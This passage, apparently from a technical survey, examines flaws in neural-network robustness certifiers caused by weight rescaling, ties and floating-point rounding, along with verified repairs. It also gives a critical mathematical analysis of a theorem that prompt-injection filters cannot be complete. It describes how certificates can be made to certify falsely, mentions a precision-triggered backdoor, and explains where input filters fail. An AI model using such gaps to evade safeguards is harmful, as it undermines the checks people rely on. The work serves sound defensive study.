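To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves the output of a ReLU network essentially unchanged, so the network was no more robust than before. But GloRo's code now reported that the network classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, the researchers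 found images within that radius that the network classified differently.

Another flaw concerned exact ties. When looking for the strongest rival of the winning class, the code excluded every class whose score equalled the winner's, instead of only the winner. An image with all scores equal therefore had no rivals, and the code certified it for any radius, although it lies on the decision boundary, where the correct radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an image by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues confirmed that this works on networks for three image sets.

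Rounding caused the remaining flaw. With weights of about 10^−38, near the smallest numbers that float32 stores at full precision, the code computed L = 0 and certified every output at every radius.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a formal specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, every input that produces those scores keeps its class within distance ε. The program uses exact fractions instead of floating point. It computes norms by Gram iteration, truncates matrix entries to 16 decimal places to keep the fractions short, and adds a bound on the resulting error. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. That average is never below √x, so each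 new guess is an upper bound. For √2, a starting guess of 2 leads to 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.414216.

The verified program loses very little certified accuracy. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo, it certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's own code. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which certifying each image takes about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

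Users still have to trust Dafny, its compiler and a few standard facts about norms that the proof assumes as axioms. The proof also assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers, which no deployed network does.

### Counterexamples to the verified certifier

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding can produce false proofs from complete verifiers, by searching for inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary. Lipschitz certificates usually stop well short of the boundary, so their slack might have been enough to absorb the rounding. In March 2026, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that it is not, using the Dafny certifier as the target. The search works as follows:

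1. Start from a test image and use DeepFool, an attack program, to find a nearby image with a different class.
2. Bisect the line between them to find an image x′ just across the boundary, and an image x on the near side whose certified radius reaches x′.
3. Move x away from the boundary for as long as its certificate still covers x′.
4. Check the distance and the certificate in exact fractions, and confirm that the network gives the two images different classes.

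Murray collected 30 such pairs for each of three networks in each of float16, float32 and float64. They exist because the margin near the boundary is as small as the rounding error. A bound L that is ten times too large shrinks the radius tenfold, but it does not help if the computed margin is positive only because of rounding. The radii were far too small to matter in practice in float32, but some were large enough to be meaningful in float16.

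At the radii that researchers normally use, Murray found counterexamples only for deliberately altered networks. The alteration adds between one million and four million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect again in the output layer, much like the 100 in the three-digit example. Near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1/16 apart, so the rounding error is large, but the Lipschitz bound doesn't change because it doesn't depend on biases. The search started from certified test images and found ordinary 8-bit images that refute 24 certificates for MNIST, 204 for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 370 for CIFAR-10. It found no counterexamples for the unaltered networks, but this doesn't prove that none exist.

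### Subtracting the rounding error from the margin

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-valued network and adds bounds on how far the program can stray from that network. Let s be the computed margin at x. Suppose that rounding changes the margin by at most E₁ at x and by at most E₂ at any input within ε of x. The real margin at x is then at least s − E₁. At an input x′ within ε, the real margin is at least s − E₁ − L·ε, and the computed one is at least s − E₁ − L·ε − E₂. The class therefore stays the same if

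s − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

In the three-digit example, rounding changes the score by at most 0.5 near x = 0.51, so the condition becomes 1 − ε − 0.5 − 0.5 > 0. This never holds, so the certifier correctly certifies no radius there. At x = 3 the condition is 3 − ε − 1 > 0, which holds for any radius ε below 2.

For a whole network, the error bounds build up layer by layer. If the numbers entering a layer are off by at most D, those leaving it are off by at most slightly more than ‖W‖ · D, plus the layer's own rounding error. This rounding error grows with the number of inputs and the size of the values. The certifier must also prove that no result exceeds the largest number in the format (overflow), because the error formulas fail when that happens.

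The table gives certified accuracy in float32. The last column uses an additional float64 run of the network to measure some of the errors instead of assuming their worst-case values. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits, here with 62 classes.

| Network | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With a float64 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
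| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST networks have the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the difference between them. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while L·ε grows with the radius. The input vector is about 207 times as long as the radius for CIFAR-10, but only 35 times as long for EMNIST.

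In float64, the correction has no measurable downside. In float16, the method certifies no images, because the error bound for a layer with n inputs grows at least in proportion to n/2048, and n is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for the network's rounding, loses much more in float32. Its certified accuracy fell from 49.4% to 17.5% on Fashion MNIST and from 41.3% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, even though Murray chose a configuration that undercounts the rounding. (ERAN's figures are for a somewhat smaller set of image changes.)

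Murray developed the theory in conversation with ChatGPT and used Claude Code to write about 9,000 lines of proof for the proof assistant Rocq. Rocq checks every step, so the main human task was checking that the definitions and theorems were the intended ones. Murray's certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines. No proof covers it, but it reproduces the Dafny program's results. It runs Gram iteration in float64 and bounds the errors, which cuts the CIFAR-10 norm computation from hours to 19.5 seconds.

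The hardware and the software that drives it must also follow the rounding rules that the theory assumes. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, does not fully follow them in float32, because it replaces extremely small results with zero. Murray ran the networks with different software and worked out larger error terms for systems that behave like TensorFlow. The bounds hold for any order of summation, but they do not yet cover chips that multiply in float16 and add in float32. Such details can matter for security because, according to Murray, Attila Szász and co-authors built networks with a backdoor that a change in summation order or precision can activate.

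### Rounding outwards

The standard fix for verifiers that compute with intervals is to round every lower end down and every upper end up. Take the network ReLU(x + 100) − 100 on [0.4, 0.6]. On the three-digit computer, the sum lies in [100.4, 100.6], which widens to [100, 101], so the score lies in [0, 1]. The verifier can no longer prove that the score is positive, but it also cannot give a false proof. That interval also contains the program's own results of 0 and 1. Any forward interval pass that uses the program's number format and order of operations will contain the program's results, because rounding to the nearest number never moves a result past an end that was rounded outwards.

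This protection is easy to lose. Tsao and Talbot note that PyRAT rounds outwards on CPUs, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which offers no control over rounding direction. Other tools round their bounds correctly but then pass the hard cases to a mixed-integer solver, which may not round correctly.

Tsao and Talbot's solver JET performs the whole search on a graphics processor with outward rounding. It treats each neuron as an unknown in an interval and each step of the network as a constraint. For example, given x = y + z, it narrows x to the range of y + z, y to that of x − z, and z to that of x − y. The property being checked can therefore narrow the intervals of the inputs too. When narrowing stops helping, JET splits an interval, and it gives up on boxes narrower than 0.000001. It needs no on/off variables for ReLUs because it handles the maximum directly.

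JET's constraints are the network's equations over the real numbers, so its proofs account for rounding errors in the solver but not in the network itself. Users also have to trust JET's code, its translation of the network file and the graphics processor's directed rounding.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also output a proof that others can check without trusting the search that found it. For the earlier score 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x, the proof again has one case for each state of the neuron. If the neuron is off, for example, a score of zero or less would mean 0.5 − x ≤ 0. Adding the condition x ≤ 0 gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is impossible.

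In a larger network, the proof is a tree of such cases, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker multiplies the constraints by these numbers, adds the resulting constraints together and confirms that their sum cannot be satisfied. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. In 2022, Omri Isac and co-authors added proofs of this kind to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex.

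If the checker uses exact fractions, rounding in the verifier is harmless, because a wrong multiplier makes the check fail. The checker is much simpler than the verifier, so it is easier to verify formally. But the checker has to read the right weights and property, and the proof is still about the real-valued network.

Proof assistants reduce the trusted code further, to a small core that checks every logical step. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) provides a library for the proof assistant Isabelle that can import networks from TensorFlow.js. The library defines a network both as a graph of neurons and as a sequence of layers, and includes a proof that the two definitions agree for networks that fit both. Users can prove properties of an imported network inside Isabelle, though the worked examples are very small.

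The proof does not cover the import of the network into Isabelle. Isabelle treats the weights as real numbers, and the documentation gives one of them as −4.7318925857543945. The exact value of that float32 weight has 20 decimal places, so the printed number is off by about 3 · 10^−17. An error of this size is almost certainly harmless, but no theorem in the library connects the imported network to the program that runs in the browser. Lean, another proof assistant, has been used to check a general theorem, independent of any particular weights, about prompt filters for language models.

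### Certificates for secret weights

All these checks require access to the weights, which companies often keep secret. The zero-knowledge proofs of Zhong and colleagues, published in August 2026, remove this requirement. The owner publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the owner from switching to different weights later. The owner then runs CROWN privately and proves that the committed weights satisfy each step of the resulting bound. The input, the radius and the network's architecture are public. For the digit classifiers with 2.9 million parameters, anyone can check the proof in about 10 seconds. Earlier work on the related property of fairness handled networks with only about 100 parameters.

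The cryptography works with whole numbers, so the system multiplies each value by a scale factor and rounds. With a factor of 100, 0.37 and 1.25 become 37 and 125. Their product is 4,625, which has a factor of 10,000. Converting it back to a factor of 100 and rounding gives 46, which represents 0.46 instead of 0.4625. The network in the proof therefore differs slightly from the one that runs in floating point.

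Users no longer have to trust the owner's verifier or its hardware, but they must trust the cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proof. They must also trust that the owner answers their queries with the committed network, unless the owner proves this separately for each answer.

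## A continuity theorem about prompt filters for language models

Continuity can also be used to prove that a guarantee is impossible. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) does this for filters against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in the text that a language model reads.

A filter here is a function D that takes a prompt x and passes a prompt D(x), possibly rewritten, to the model. A continuous score f(x) measures how far the model's response to x departs from what its developers intended. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ and unsafe if its score is above τ. The theorem, published in April 2026, concerns three properties:

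- D is continuous, so it treats nearly identical prompts in nearly the same way.
- D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- D is complete, meaning that f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

If the space of prompts is connected and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, no filter has all three properties, but a filter can have any two. Passing every prompt through unchanged gives the first two, replacing every prompt with the same safe one gives the first and third, and a filter that jumps at the threshold can have the last two.

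### An input that the filter cannot change

A set is open if it contains, along with each of its points, all points close enough to it. A space is connected if nobody can divide it into two nonempty open sets that don't overlap. The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose a sequence of safe inputs approaches a point z. D leaves each of them unchanged, so by continuity D(z) = z.
2. The safe set is open, because f is continuous and a score below τ stays below τ nearby.
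3. If the safe set contained every point that its members approach, the rest of the space would be open too. The two sets would then divide the space, which is impossible.
4. Safe inputs therefore approach some point z that is not safe. Its score is at most τ, as a limit of scores below τ, and at least τ, because z is not safe. So f(z) = τ.
5. By step 1, D(z) = z. The filter's output at z has a score of exactly τ, so D is not complete.

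By the intermediate value theorem, the score reaches τ somewhere on a line segment from a safe input to an unsafe one. The first such point is z. The filter leaves every point before z unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves z unchanged.

For example, let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The filter must leave 0.5 unchanged, but it can send every x above 0.5 to 1 − x. This filter is continuous and brings all the unsafe inputs strictly below the threshold. It fails only at x = 0.5, where the score equals the threshold.

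Making the filter random does not remove this failure. If the expected score of its output is continuous and equals f(x) for every safe input x, then the expected score at z is τ. The output at z therefore either always scores τ or sometimes scores higher.

### When inputs stay above the threshold

Bhatt and colleagues prove two stronger results with added assumptions. Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L and D has Lipschitz constant K, and let d be the distance from x to z. Since D(z) = z, the output D(x) is within K · d of z, and so

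f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · d.

For inputs near z, the filter's outputs can therefore score slightly below the threshold, but not far below it. In the example, L = K = 1, and the filter 1 − x attains the bound by mapping an input of 0.6 to an output with a score of 0.4.

Bhatt and colleagues infer that a chain of software tools after the filter widens the band of failures, because the tools' Lipschitz constants multiply. But the Lipschitz bound guarantees an output score within 0.1 of τ only for inputs within 0.1/(L · K) of z, and that distance shrinks as K grows.

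The second result gives a condition under which some inputs stay above the threshold. Let ℓ be the largest change in score that the filter causes per unit of distance it moves an input. The filter moves x by at most (K + 1) · d, since x is d away from z and D(x) is at most K · d away from it. It therefore lowers the score by at most ℓ(K + 1) · d, and any input with

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) · d

stays unsafe. The inputs that satisfy this condition form an open set, so if there is one, there is a whole region of them.

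Take f(x, y) = 10x + y with τ = 0, and a filter that can change only y. If the score is positive, the filter subtracts half of it from y. Moving y by one unit changes the score by 1, so ℓ = 1, and K is about 5.1. Moving away from the origin, the score can rise by 10.05 per unit of distance, while the filter can remove at most 6.1. Some inputs must therefore stay unsafe. (In fact all unsafe inputs do, because the filter only halves their scores.)

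If the filter subtracts twice the score instead, a score of 3 becomes −3, and every unsafe input becomes safe. K is then about 20, so the condition fails. The condition depends on both the filter and the scores, and any filter that brings every score down to τ or below violates it.

### Buridan's ass and islands of unsafe inputs

An older continuity argument gives a stronger conclusion for some filters. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical mechanism can always make a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input varies continuously. The name refers to a hungry ass between two bales of hay. If the bales are at 0 and 1 and the ass starts at x, its position after a time t is a continuous function of x that equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. So for every t, there are starting points from which the ass has not reached either bale. In *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, Lamport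 and Palais (2017) set out the mathematics of this principle, which requires a definition of continuity for maps between sets of functions.

The same argument applies to a driver who must either cross a railway line or wait for the train. For some arrival times, the car is on the track when the train comes. A rule to stop when in doubt does not help, because the driver still has to decide whether he is in doubt. Random disturbances make it hard to cause such a case on purpose, but it can still happen by accident.

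Lamport also considers an aeroplane that cannot stop and must pass a balloon. If it starts far enough to the left or right of the balloon, or far enough above or below, it passes on that side. Starting points along the edge of a large rectangle therefore lead to a loop of positions around the balloon. By the same shrinking argument as for the topological degree, some starting point inside the rectangle leads to a collision.

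This reasoning also works for filters. Suppose the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 are unsafe and those on both sides are safe. A continuous filter D that leaves safe inputs unchanged has D(0.4) = 0.4 and D(0.6) = 0.6. By the intermediate value theorem, it sends some input to 0.5, in the middle of the unsafe range. With several dimensions, the aeroplane argument gives the same result if the inputs fill ordinary space and the unsafe ones form an island surrounded by safe ones. Every point of the island, including the most harmful, is then the filter's output for some input. This requires no condition on slopes, but it assumes that unsafe prompts form islands, and there seems to be no evidence on that.

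### Text is discrete

Prompts are strings of characters, with no continuous path from one to another, so the space of prompts is not connected and the theorem does not apply to it directly. Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of observed scores extends to a continuous function on a connected space. *From Discrete to Continuous*, a page on the project's website, concludes "Your benchmark is enough" from an example with four prompts, scores of 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, and a threshold of 0.50.

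But extending the scores does not make the filter continuous, and the formal statement on another page, *Continuous Relaxation (Tietze Bridge)*, still assumes a continuous D. Even a filter that extends continuously can be complete on the actual prompts. Suppose the four prompts lie on a line at 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, with f(x) = x. Suppose also that D leaves every point up to 0.5 unchanged, then falls in a straight line to 0.12 at x = 0.76 and stays at 0.12. This D is continuous, leaves both safe prompts unchanged and turns both unsafe prompts into the first safe one. The theorem's conclusion is correct, since D leaves the point 0.5 unchanged, but no prompt lies there.

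*Formal Framework* argues that real filters are "effectively continuous", for example because a learned classifier computes a continuous score. But the classifier's decision still jumps where that score crosses its threshold. Bhatt and colleagues exclude discrete classifiers from the theorem, although their introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure they study. The assumptions fit better if a filter continuously adjusts the vectors that represent a model's input, since vectors can vary continuously.

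A filter may also refuse a prompt instead of rewriting it. If a refusal counts as an output separate from all prompts, a filter that passes some inputs and refuses others must be discontinuous on a connected space. *Limitations & Counter-examples* lists such filters as outside the theorem, along with filters on the model's output, human review and changes to the model's training.

A computer can make this jump without violating Buridan's Principle. Lamport explains that a computer normally stores each bit as a voltage in one of two separate ranges, so its decisions do not depend on a continuous input. It may remain undecided when it reads a signal that is still changing. Designers then allow extra time for the voltage to settle, because the probability of still being undecided falls exponentially with time. A filter that reads stored text does not have this problem.

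### Failure exactly at the threshold

When the theorem guarantees only an output that scores exactly τ, the failure may be harmless. Bhatt and colleagues recommend choosing τ so that the model behaves acceptably at that score, for example by refusing politely. *The Engineering Prescription* calls the impossibility "operationally uninteresting" in that case.

Allowing small changes to safe inputs can remove even this failure. In the example with f(x) = x, let D(x) = 0.8x for x ≤ 0.5 and D(x) = 0.4 for x > 0.5. This filter is continuous, changes safe scores by at most 0.1 and never gives an output score above 0.4. Bhatt and colleagues write that the impossibility still holds when such changes are allowed, but their theorem for changes of up to ε proves only that some output has a score of at least τ − ε, which does not rule out a complete filter.

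Unsafe inputs are harder to avoid when they lie between safe ones. Suppose the inputs from 0.4 to 0.6 are the unsafe ones and D moves each safe input by less than 0.1. Then D sends safe inputs near 0.4 to outputs below 0.5 and safe inputs near 0.6 to outputs above 0.5, so by continuity it still sends some input to 0.5, which is unsafe.

### Must a complete filter lose information?

Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets that does not require continuity. If a filter D leaves safe inputs unchanged and makes every output safe, it must send two different inputs to the same output. For any unsafe input u, the output D(u) is safe, so D leaves D(u) unchanged. D therefore sends both u and D(u) to D(u).

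*Discrete Impossibility* treats this loss of information as an unavoidable drawback of a complete filter, because the model can no longer tell whether the original prompt was safe or an attack. But the filter's purpose is to keep harmful requests from reaching the model. If investigators need the original prompt, the software can record it before filtering, as Bhatt and colleagues recommend. The continuous theorem proves that no complete filter of a certain kind exists, whereas the finite theorem allows complete filters and describes one of their properties. The two theorems do not support the same conclusion, although *From Discrete to Continuous* claims that they do.

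The description of the project's code, *Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, extends the impossibility to any mechanism that prevents the set of unchanged inputs from being exactly the safe region. This adds nothing, because if all safe inputs are unchanged and the set of unchanged inputs is not exactly the safe region, then by definition some input that is not safe is also unchanged.

### The Lean proof and the experiments

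Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory in the proof assistant Lean, with about 360 theorems in 46 files and no unproved steps. This is strong evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but Lean does not check whether real filters satisfy those assumptions. For example, the same files contain an earlier version of the steepness theorem that has a valid proof but applies to no input. It uses L instead of ℓ, so it covers only inputs whose score exceeds τ by more than L(K + 1) · d, which is impossible because f cannot rise by more than L · d over a distance d.

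The inputs with a score of exactly τ can have positive volume even when f has a finite Lipschitz constant. This happens, for example, when the score rises to τ, stays flat for a while and then rises again. The paper's remark that a finite Lipschitz constant guarantees zero volume is therefore false, and the Lean files leave it out.

The main experiment scored two OpenAI models, with a third model as the judge. It sorted prompts into a grid of 25 by 25 cells by how indirectly they ask for unsafe content and how strongly they invoke authority. The largest run, on gpt-3.5-turbo, filled 82 cells, of which 66 were above the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues report that the theorem predicted all 66 cells that stayed unsafe after filtering, with no errors. But the filter in this test was the identity map, which changes nothing. With D(x) = x, ℓ is 0, and the predicted and observed sets are both the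 cells with f(x) > τ, so they would agree for any data.

Six other filters moved cells by a limited number of grid steps. As the limit rose from one step to eight, the number of cells that stayed unsafe fell from 55 to 0. These filters are discontinuous, so their success does not contradict the theorem. They moved points on a grid rather than rewriting actual prompts, so the result does not show that such a filter would work in practice.

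Only one test used a filter that changes its inputs and should fail on some of them according to the steepness condition. Bhatt and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the 82 scores and moved every cell at an angle of 89.5 degrees to the direction of steepest descent. They measured ℓ = 0.86 and K = 1.05, so ℓ(K + 1) was about 1.8, while the steepest rise in the data was 23.6. The condition predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and all three did.

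This is weak evidence about real filters. At 89.5 degrees, a small move lowers the smoothed score at less than 1% of the fastest possible rate, so the filter could hardly have worked, and 68 cells were unsafe afterwards. The filter also moved all 82 cells, although the theorem requires it to leave the safe ones unchanged. The cell that stood in for z had a score 0.375 away from the threshold, but the theorem requires the two to be equal. Bhatt and colleagues expect this gap to vanish on a finer grid.

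Their estimates for another model, Llama-3-8B, are contradictory. They assume a filter that sends each input to the nearest safe one, which by definition leaves no input above the threshold. But they estimate a rise of about 5, which exceeds their estimate of 2 for ℓ(K + 1) and would mean that some inputs stay unsafe, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

### Wider readings of the theorem

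The paper appears to have no formal published reply. HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* (2026) calls it a "narrower theorem" about continuous filters on connected spaces. A blog post, *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), presents it as one of two formal proofs that nobody can fully solve prompt injection in AI agents. That reading is too broad, because the theorem does not cover refusals, output filters or changes to the model.

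Other impossibility claims from 2026 rest on different arguments. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a proof that every finite set of guardrails lets some prompt through. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) rules out perfect prevention within current model architectures, assuming that a model's weights do not cancel the effect of every adversarial change to its input. Neither result would make the continuity assumption more realistic for text filters.
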